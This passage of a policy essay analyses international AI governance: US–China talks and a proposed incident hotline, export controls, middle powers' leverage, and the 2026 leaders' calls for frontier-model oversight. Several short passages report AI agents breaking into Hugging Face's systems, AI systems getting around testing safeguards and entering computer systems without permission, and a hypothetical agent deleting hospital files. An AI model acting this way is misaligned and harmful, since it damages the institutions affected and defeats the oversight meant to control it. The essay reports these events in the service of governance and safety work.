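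The F-35 programme shows that a country can contribute to such a partnership and still lose access to what it produces. Turkey put more than $1 billion into the programme and made parts for the aircraft. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey never received its planes. Britain also contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb.

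Belfield compares the allied project with projects run by a private company and by a single government. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The ranking would be more useful if it distinguished today's companies from companies under the strict regulation he proposes in the same paper. Good regulation might achieve much of what he wants without a single project.

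He concedes that his plan "would be a concentration of power", reducing the number of frontier projects in the West from perhaps four to perhaps one. He argues that the cost of training already limits the frontier to a few giants, and that several governments would be harder to corrupt than one company or one president. He also wants strong oversight, for example from Congress and the courts. But those are American institutions, so they would protect Americans from the project better than they would protect anyone else.

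China would remain outside the partnership and might feel threatened. Belfield suggests that the partners could reassure it by sharing some of their safety assessments and perhaps allowing inspections. Poorer countries would also be outside. He acknowledges that they have a claim based on fairness, because they bear some of the risk, but points out that international agreements often look more like deals. He leaves for further research the question of what these countries could bargain with.

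### Whether sharing without control creates dependence

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that current plans are likely to strengthen the countries that already lead and may leave the others dependent on them. Dennis and colleagues share this worry and add that a country that planned around a promised benefit could end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdrew it.

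Wiaterek and Snoeij point to two earlier attempts at sharing. The first involves genetic material for research, such as virus samples, which poorer countries have often supplied without getting a fair share of the resulting medicines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford. The second involves outer space, which states have agreed to explore for the benefit of all countries, although most still have little space technology of their own.

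Their essay covers both cases briefly, and the full record is less bleak. Vaccine manufacturers needed Indonesia's flu samples, and its refusal led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers that receive such samples promise some of their products or other help in return. People all over the world use the American satellite navigation system GPS for free. But the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and the European Union spent billions of euros on its own system, partly to avoid depending on GPS. Benefit-sharing can work very well for users, though those who can afford an alternative may still want one.

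Wiaterek and Snoeij hope that a country such as India, a huge market for American AI companies, could demand better terms for itself and others. Countries could also pool resources to build their own models.

The usual objection to sharing control is that it would spread dangerous capabilities. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Model weights are much easier to copy than a reactor. Each additional developer could also put more pressure on the others to cut corners on safety.

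This is a serious objection to giving away weights or large numbers of unrestricted chips, but it doesn't apply in the same way to giving governments a vote on training runs. A government can veto a training run without having a copy of the model. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. Countries could share control this way without any of them becoming able to build the model alone.

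A government cannot vote sensibly on a training run without information about it, and some of that information could help a rival or a spy. If 20 countries each had a veto, one of them could block a useful medical model to win a concession on trade. The leading country would also have to accept limits on its most valuable technology, and the United States shows little sign of accepting them. A country with a vital part of the chip supply chain might get a vote anyway, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

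Countries that cannot get a vote could still ask for protection against a sudden loss of access. A provider could promise several months' notice before cutting off a hospital or a power company. It could also leave the weights of an older, less dangerous model with a neutral country, which would release them if the provider broke its promise. These protections would make the recipient harder to threaten, though it would still have no say over frontier AI.

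## What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed that humans should take part in other military decisions. Neither government has accepted any limit on its AI's capabilities or pace of development.

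### Why these two countries matter most

American and Chinese developers train almost all frontier models, so a limit that bound only other countries would hardly affect frontier development. If the two governments agreed on a limit, most other countries would struggle to break it, because they depend on chips that American companies design. But these two governments are the hardest to bring to an agreement, because each fears that its own restraint would benefit the other.

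In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which calls to slow down grow louder while everyone speeds up. Li heads the institute for technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, a Beijing think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Li argues that the two countries would set an important example if they found a way to control the pace of development together. This is close to what this debate calls pacing, but a think-tank article does not commit the Chinese government to any policy.

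### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The idea of an emergency line for AI predates the incidents of 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese side seemed serious about setting one up when Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. The two presidents authorised talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024.

The Americans sent a large delegation with high hopes. Four attendees said the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

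The two governments had also come to Geneva for different purposes. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised discussion of risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese government saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. An official with that aim would naturally raise the policy that was damaging the relationship most, so the Chinese interest in chips may not have been an attempt to avoid discussing risk, though the Americans still had hardly anyone to discuss loss of control with.

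Biden and Xi did reach an understanding on nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, that November. In the wording their governments published, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A military could keep that promise and still let AI analyse satellite warnings, and an officer with only a few minutes to check an AI's warning might have little choice but to trust it.

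The Lima understanding created no legal duty and no inspections. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to it, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found that it was not particularly interested.

### Beijing, May 2026

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people across industry and government saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Mythos 5, which the US government suspended in June, was a later version. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

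The two governments described the outcome of that visit differently. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed on talks between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had instead spoken of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

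Rivals can easily discuss non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, because both governments can oppose them without limiting their own projects. But this kind of protocol would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face two months later, because nobody had stolen a model.

### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. A few days earlier, Bessent had told reporters that the United States was proposing a system for the two countries to notify each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Trump then wrote on social media that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

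Each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese passage on AI is item seven in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

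| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both countries adopt "super intelligence" | Not among the eight items |

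Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry later said it "respects the US side's wording", but did not adopt it. In the American version, the new term covers only "applicable technologies", according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The disagreement could matter once officials have to use the channel. Neither government has defined an incident, and a government that wanted to avoid an embarrassing report could argue that the system responsible was AI but not SI.

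The governments had therefore committed to exchanging views and setting up a channel, but had set no date for opening it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could be just as useful for AI as the channel, since soldiers may be the first to notice an AI attack on a military network.

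CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, as Xi went home, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that a leading country does not open up its technology to others.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump sounded more flexible in early November. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. In fact, China has required companies since 2023 to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though those rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say.

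On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Testing before release was a more ambitious subject than anything in the September texts, but the Chinese government had not promised such an exchange. Bessent warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

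Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They agreed to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some guardrails on AI, at least minimal ones, were a good thing, but that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credited Reuters. The next day he announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KIOS's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, had no details on what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

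Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the same interview, he also said the agreement applied to "major military actions".

A promise about military decisions covers much more than a promise about major military operations. A drone that picks out and destroys a truck by itself has made a military decision, but the strike is not a major military operation. Banning AI from making such decisions alone would go beyond American policy, which the Pentagon revised in 2023 and which allows autonomous weapons if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Banning AI from launching major operations alone would change little, because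 no government is known to want AI to launch an invasion. A requirement that a human be "involved" could also be met by someone who presses a button whenever a machine recommends it.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) summarises the Chinese readout similarly, with no mention of military decisions. Both governments published the nuclear understanding in 2024. The 2026 agreement would be broader, but so far it rests on one American official's description of a conversation, and it would be unwise to count on it until both governments have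 put the same terms in writing.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November has begun. KIOS and AsiaOne report what the leaders and Bessent said, but neither describes a working session of experts.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company gets into a Wuhan hospital's network and starts deleting files. In China this would look like an American attack. A channel would let US officials tell Chinese officials that the US government had not ordered it, whether the agent was still active, and how to shut it out.

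Washington could not send that message unless it knew about the agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Those reports would have to arrive quickly. A California law passed in 2025 gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, which is reasonable for an investigation but too slow to help a hospital under attack. A reporting rule also has to specify whether the deadline is counted from when the incident happens or from when the company discovers it. In the Medicare case, that choice could have shifted the deadline by weeks.

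Next, the two governments have to agree on which incidents require notice. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but produce many more notices. If American agents broke into 300 Chinese systems a year and did serious damage in three, officials in Beijing would receive 300 notices and might be slow to read the three about serious damage. Under Chan's threshold they would receive only those three, but each would arrive after the damage was done.

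Governments would not have to choose if they used a scale with several levels. Nuclear regulators grade events from 1 to 7, so that a minor leak and a meltdown do not get the same response. Governments could put minor AI break-ins in a monthly list and report within hours anything that threatened a hospital or a power grid. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Li Yan recommends combining incident notification with red lines for high-risk conduct, which would make some events reportable even if they did no harm.

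The Cold War hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. An AI hotline would also need engineers at both ends, since the useful part of a message might be a list of network addresses to block. Triolo thinks the engineers could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

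Even a well-staffed line can fail for political reasons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue an integral part of building strategic stability between the two countries, according to Sina's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么？* (2026). This gives the dialogue prestige, but could also make it more likely to be disrupted by an unrelated dispute. China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. An incident channel would be more reliable if technicians ran it separately from the dialogue and tested it every week.

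The last requirement is to protect secrets. A full explanation of how an agent broke into a hospital could show the other government how to do the same, and might reveal how the developer trained the agent. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The two governments could limit the first message to what the victim needs to stop the attack, and send the rest once the weakness is repaired. They could also promise not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions. Otherwise, a Chinese official would hesitate to report an accident to a government that already alleges that Chinese models have taken part in cyberattacks.

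A government could still lie. If China attacked an American company and then reported an accident, Washington could not tell from the message alone that the report was false. A report is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything and includes real help in stopping the attack. Other governments would soon stop believing one that kept reporting convenient accidents.

### Export controls and mutual suspicion

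On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence, though Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders. After the trip, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips. He said he would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

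American officials see these controls as a way to protect their lead. Chinese officials are more likely to see them as confirmation that talk of safety is a cover for holding China back, a complaint already made in Geneva. The controls also make any real limit harder to accept, because a country they keep a year behind would be agreeing to stay behind. Xi alluded to the problem in Washington when he said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

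Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, but the two governments have not set up a forum for that bargain. Their new Board of Trade deals with non-sensitive goods, which leaves advanced chips and AI "outside the room", as CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* puts it. The AI dialogue is meant for discussing risks and benefits. Keeping the subjects apart means that a dispute over chips need not delay an incident channel, but it would make limits on AI development harder to negotiate, because China would want something in return.

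The suspicion is mutual. The Los Angeles Times reported that many people in Washington believe China got the better of the United States when it joined the World Trade Organization and again in cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration. In April 2026 the White House also accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, meaning that they trained their own models to copy the American models' answers. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

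Americans also disagree about what China wants. Some, including Scott Kennedy of CSIS, think Chinese leaders care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI first. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is behind by choice. He points out that leading Chinese developers complain of having too little compute, and that some have said they may never catch up. If Kennedy is right, China may see no reason to make concessions over a danger that American companies are creating. If Remler is right, China has more to give up, and an American government confident of its lead may see no need to ask for concessions.

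China has not offered to slow AI development either. Xi has asked for human control of AI and cooperation against its misuse, but a government can support both while its companies develop AI as fast as their supply of chips allows.

### Whether the channel could lead to more

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to settle. The Shenzhen meeting produced little evidence to the contrary. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

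More hopeful observers do not claim that much has happened yet. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management could make the recent stability last longer.

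Nuclear arms control also began with modest steps. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war, and in 1972 they agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles. The hotline did not cause the later agreements, which required satellites that could count missiles and Soviet leaders who no longer felt far behind the United States. Neither condition has a close equivalent in AI yet. The first missile limits also came nine years after the hotline, while AI developers expect their technology to change beyond recognition in two or three.

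The best evidence for the hopeful view is how far both governments have moved. In 2024 Chinese officials treated loss of control as a theoretical worry, and by September 2026 their president was raising it on the White House lawn. Within eight weeks, Trump went from refusing to negotiate any limits to announcing joint guardrails. Neither government has given anything up, and Trump could change his mind again just as fast. But a government will not make concessions to prevent a danger it considers imaginary, and that disbelief is a smaller obstacle now than it was in Geneva.

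Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and the trade truce there, since the truce runs out on 10 January, so they will have less time to discuss AI. An agreed threshold for reporting AI incidents, with a named office in each capital to receive the reports, would be more useful than another promise of guardrails.

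## What other countries can do together

The United States and China have not accepted limits on the AI they build, so other countries face risks they have little say over. Middle powers could respond by jointly setting safety conditions for developers that want their business, by securing reliable access to American or Chinese models, or by building a frontier model together. These strategies can conflict. For example, a government asking Washington for early access to a model will hesitate to threaten its developer with a fine.

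### What middle powers can bargain with

A country matters in AI if it has something that the United States, China or their developers want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

| Source of leverage | Examples of who has it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | European Union, Japan, India | A developer can withhold its product |
| Chipmaking equipment and parts | Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea | The suppliers need American technology and buyers |
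| Electricity and sites for data centres | Gulf states, Norway, Canada | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Minerals | Australia, Chile, Indonesia | China does much of the refining |
| Researchers | Canada, Britain, France, India | They can move abroad |
| Votes in international bodies | Nearly every country | The UN General Assembly can rarely compel anyone |

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, which seems to put the Netherlands in the strongest position. But the US government could stop production too, because ASML makes the machines' light source in San Diego. So far the Dutch government has used its control over the machines to support American policy, and after American lobbying it has never let ASML sell them to China. Refusing to supply American chipmakers would be a hostile act against the country that does most to defend the Netherlands.

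Cutting off a customer also encourages it to find another supplier. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies bought from other countries and began to make more themselves, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

Market access is more useful for safety, because a government can set terms of sale without cutting anyone off. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers that sell the most capable models there to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

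### Setting safety conditions together

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year worldwide and independent testing would cost it $2 billion a year. A country that provides 2 per cent of those earnings could withhold only $1 billion, so the developer would do better to leave that market than to comply. Ten such countries acting together could withhold $10 billion, so it would do better to comply. Since the developer has to test each model only once, customers in other countries would benefit too.

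The same ten countries could not make the developer slow down much. If slowing down let rivals get ahead and cost it $12 billion a year, it would rather lose the $10 billion. Middle powers can therefore use market access to get tests and incident reports more easily than to slow the race.

Developers do sometimes leave a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the European Union because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The American government may also step in on developers' behalf. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Faced with such a threat, the ten countries would have to weigh better testing against the risk of a trade war.

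Conditions of sale also don't apply to models that aren't for sale, so they would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A group of importing countries could refuse to buy the finished product unless the developer disclosed how it uses its models internally, but the group would have no inspectors in California to check the answers.

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has proposed a club, which is economists' term for a group whose members get benefits that outsiders do not. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge for carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Such a club works if outsiders want to join. That is the weakest premise of any AI club without the United States or China, because its members could not offer the most valuable benefit, access to the best models. They could offer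 each other testing expertise, computing power and a common set of rules. That might attract a country too small to test models itself, but probably not one that expects a good private deal with Washington.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks safety advocates should argue from countries' national interests instead of appealing to global governance. This makes political sense, since a prime minister has to justify spending and trade disputes to voters. But national interest can also be a reason to support global governance, as it was for Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, when he supported international oversight of AI. He said that Singapore wanted to use AI for the benefit of its people and that effective safeguards would need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

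A government looking after its own country may choose industry over safety, and the argument from national interest is weakest if it assumes otherwise. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Canada was investing $150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI. *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (Global News) reported that Canada was putting $1.6 billion into the Canadian AI company Cohere. Both investments serve the national interest, and the commercial one is more than ten times as large.

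### Securing access to other countries' models

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The summit took place within days of Washington's order cutting foreigners off from two Anthropic models, so the other leaders had a new reason to want firmer promises of access.

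Access to advanced AI can improve safety as well as productivity. Anthropic's Mythos finds flaws in software, so a bank or power company that can use it may repair its systems before an attacker gets in. But a country with excellent access is as exposed as any other to an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco. Access would also depend on the United States continuing to regard the country as a trusted partner.

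Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers to help prevent coups, and this is good advice for countries that import AI too. A hospital system that can switch between OpenAI and Anthropic is safe from the failure of either company, but the US Commerce Department can give orders to both. To protect itself from those orders, the hospital system would need a supplier outside the United States or a model whose weights it already holds. It can download the weights of open Chinese models, though Beijing can stop its companies from publishing the next version.

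Private access deals make joint safety conditions harder to maintain. Suppose ten countries each provide $1 billion of a developer's earnings, and together they demand a safety condition that would cost it $8.5 billion. If one country accepts a private offer and drops the demand, the developer would still lose $9 billion from the others by refusing, so it should comply. If two countries do, it would lose only $8 billion and can refuse. Each country would like a private deal and may expect others to hold firm. Middle powers would therefore do better to negotiate access as a group and put the safety conditions in the same contract, although the US government has every reason to negotiate with them one at a time.

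### Building a frontier model together

In April 2026 Canada and Finland agreed to explore working together on frontier models designed with safety in mind, according to the AI Governance Tracker. An agreement to explore commits neither country to a budget, and funding is the main obstacle. Canada's investment in Cohere is large by Canadian standards, but it is less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025.

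Airbus is the encouraging precedent for developing a frontier model jointly. France and West Germany founded it in 1970, when American companies dominated the market for airliners, and other European countries joined later. In 2003 it delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time. Governments were able to support it for decades partly because an airliner stays in production for many years, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. The first Airbus flew with engines designed in America, much as a joint model would probably be trained on American chips.

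A group that aimed to stay a little behind the best models would need far less money. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. At that rate, matching today's best model in two years would take a ninth as much compute. A training run that costs $3 billion now would then cost about $330 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The resulting model would keep hospitals and ministries running if Washington or Beijing cut off access to better ones, though it would not win customers from OpenAI.

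Trying to reach the frontier looks like a poor use of middle powers' money, and staying behind it is also better for safety. A joint project that tried to catch up would add another competitor to the race, and its governments would have a reason to oppose limits because they would soon gain from having none. A project that stayed behind could learn from the leaders' mistakes and give its members experts who understand large models from having built them. Those experts would also help with testing and inspection, which makes a modest joint model the easiest of these projects to combine with safety conditions.

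### The leaders' call of September 2026

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The official text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. The signatories make three demands:

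1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution.

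The institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text is more cautious. Governments would only explore the idea, and nothing in the text would let the institution stop the developer of a model that crossed a threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories did not define the thresholds or create any duty to test.

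Only governments can meet the first demand, because a company cannot make testing mandatory for itself. Eight of the signatory countries belong to the European Union, where the AI Act already requires much of this, so those eight are mainly asking other governments to adopt similar rules.

The text does not mention slowing down, but when Støre introduced it, he said that the most advanced models had to be developed at a speed that let people keep control of them.

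Press reports differ on how many countries signed, partly because some give the number of leaders and others the number of countries. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in its announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

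The call remained open to other leaders, and by the next day 21 countries and the Commission had joined, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. LaForge and Orr mention more than 30 political leaders behind a call for an international agency, which is probably the same text with later signatures.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) noted that India did not either. It suggested that some of the absent governments may have preferred to lead their own initiative, and Britain and France later promoted separate plans. Japan and South Korea were also absent, which matters more for leverage. The Netherlands and Germany were the only initial signatories with an important part of the chip supply chain.

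The signatories have some influence. The United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres, the European Union has the strictest law on frontier models, and Australia had just heard about a break-in twelve weeks late. Because Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed, the call is harder to dismiss as a European project. Guterres endorsed the proposed institution the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

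Canada shows how uncertain leadership among middle powers can be. Carney signed the call and spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Karadeglija reported that when reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, Carney's AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and the money for Bengio.

### The Paris call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, some of them by video. They included leaders from eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose stated aim is AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

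The French presidency's communiqué, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises, divides the promises according to who has to keep them:

| Who | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers together | A common framework for testing models and managing their risks; a public collection of test results that are not sensitive; better early warning of serious incidents |
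| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers; clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |
| Developers of advanced models | Public information on abilities, limits and known risks; access for independent experts; a way to shut models down; stronger internal oversight |

The tests are to cover loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The signatories will use an existing network of government AI safety bodies for this work. They also agreed to study a dedicated international mechanism for handling incidents.

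These promises are more detailed than those in the September call. A public collection of test results in a standard format would let outsiders compare models, which is hard when each developer chooses its own tests. The promise on liability is unusual, since governments rarely offer in advance to settle who pays for damage in another country.

Sources differ on who signed the declaration, and attending the meeting was not the same as signing. Global News names Japan among the first governments to endorse it, but Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports a list from the Canadian prime minister's office that does not include Japan. The governments on that list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana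 AI and Synthesia. The civil-society organisations are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, names the same six governments and adds that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union.

Five of the six governments had already signed the September call, so the only government Macron added was his own. Fifteen countries that signed in September, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, were not on the Paris list. The companies were the new element, and OpenAI signed the same text as Hugging Face four months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

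The communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A company could sign, do nothing for two years and still claim to be keeping its word.

The promise to make models stoppable also means different things for different signatories. Anthropic can switch off a model that runs on computers it controls, as it did in June. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have published the weights of many of their models and cannot stop copies running on other people's computers. The promise would have a real effect only if it changed which weights a company published.

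### Britain's G20 and China's proposed organisation

Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the Paris meeting by video, but Britain was not among the first signatories. Libnanews reports that he wants to make AI a leading issue for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, and that he has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a plan to cooperate on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

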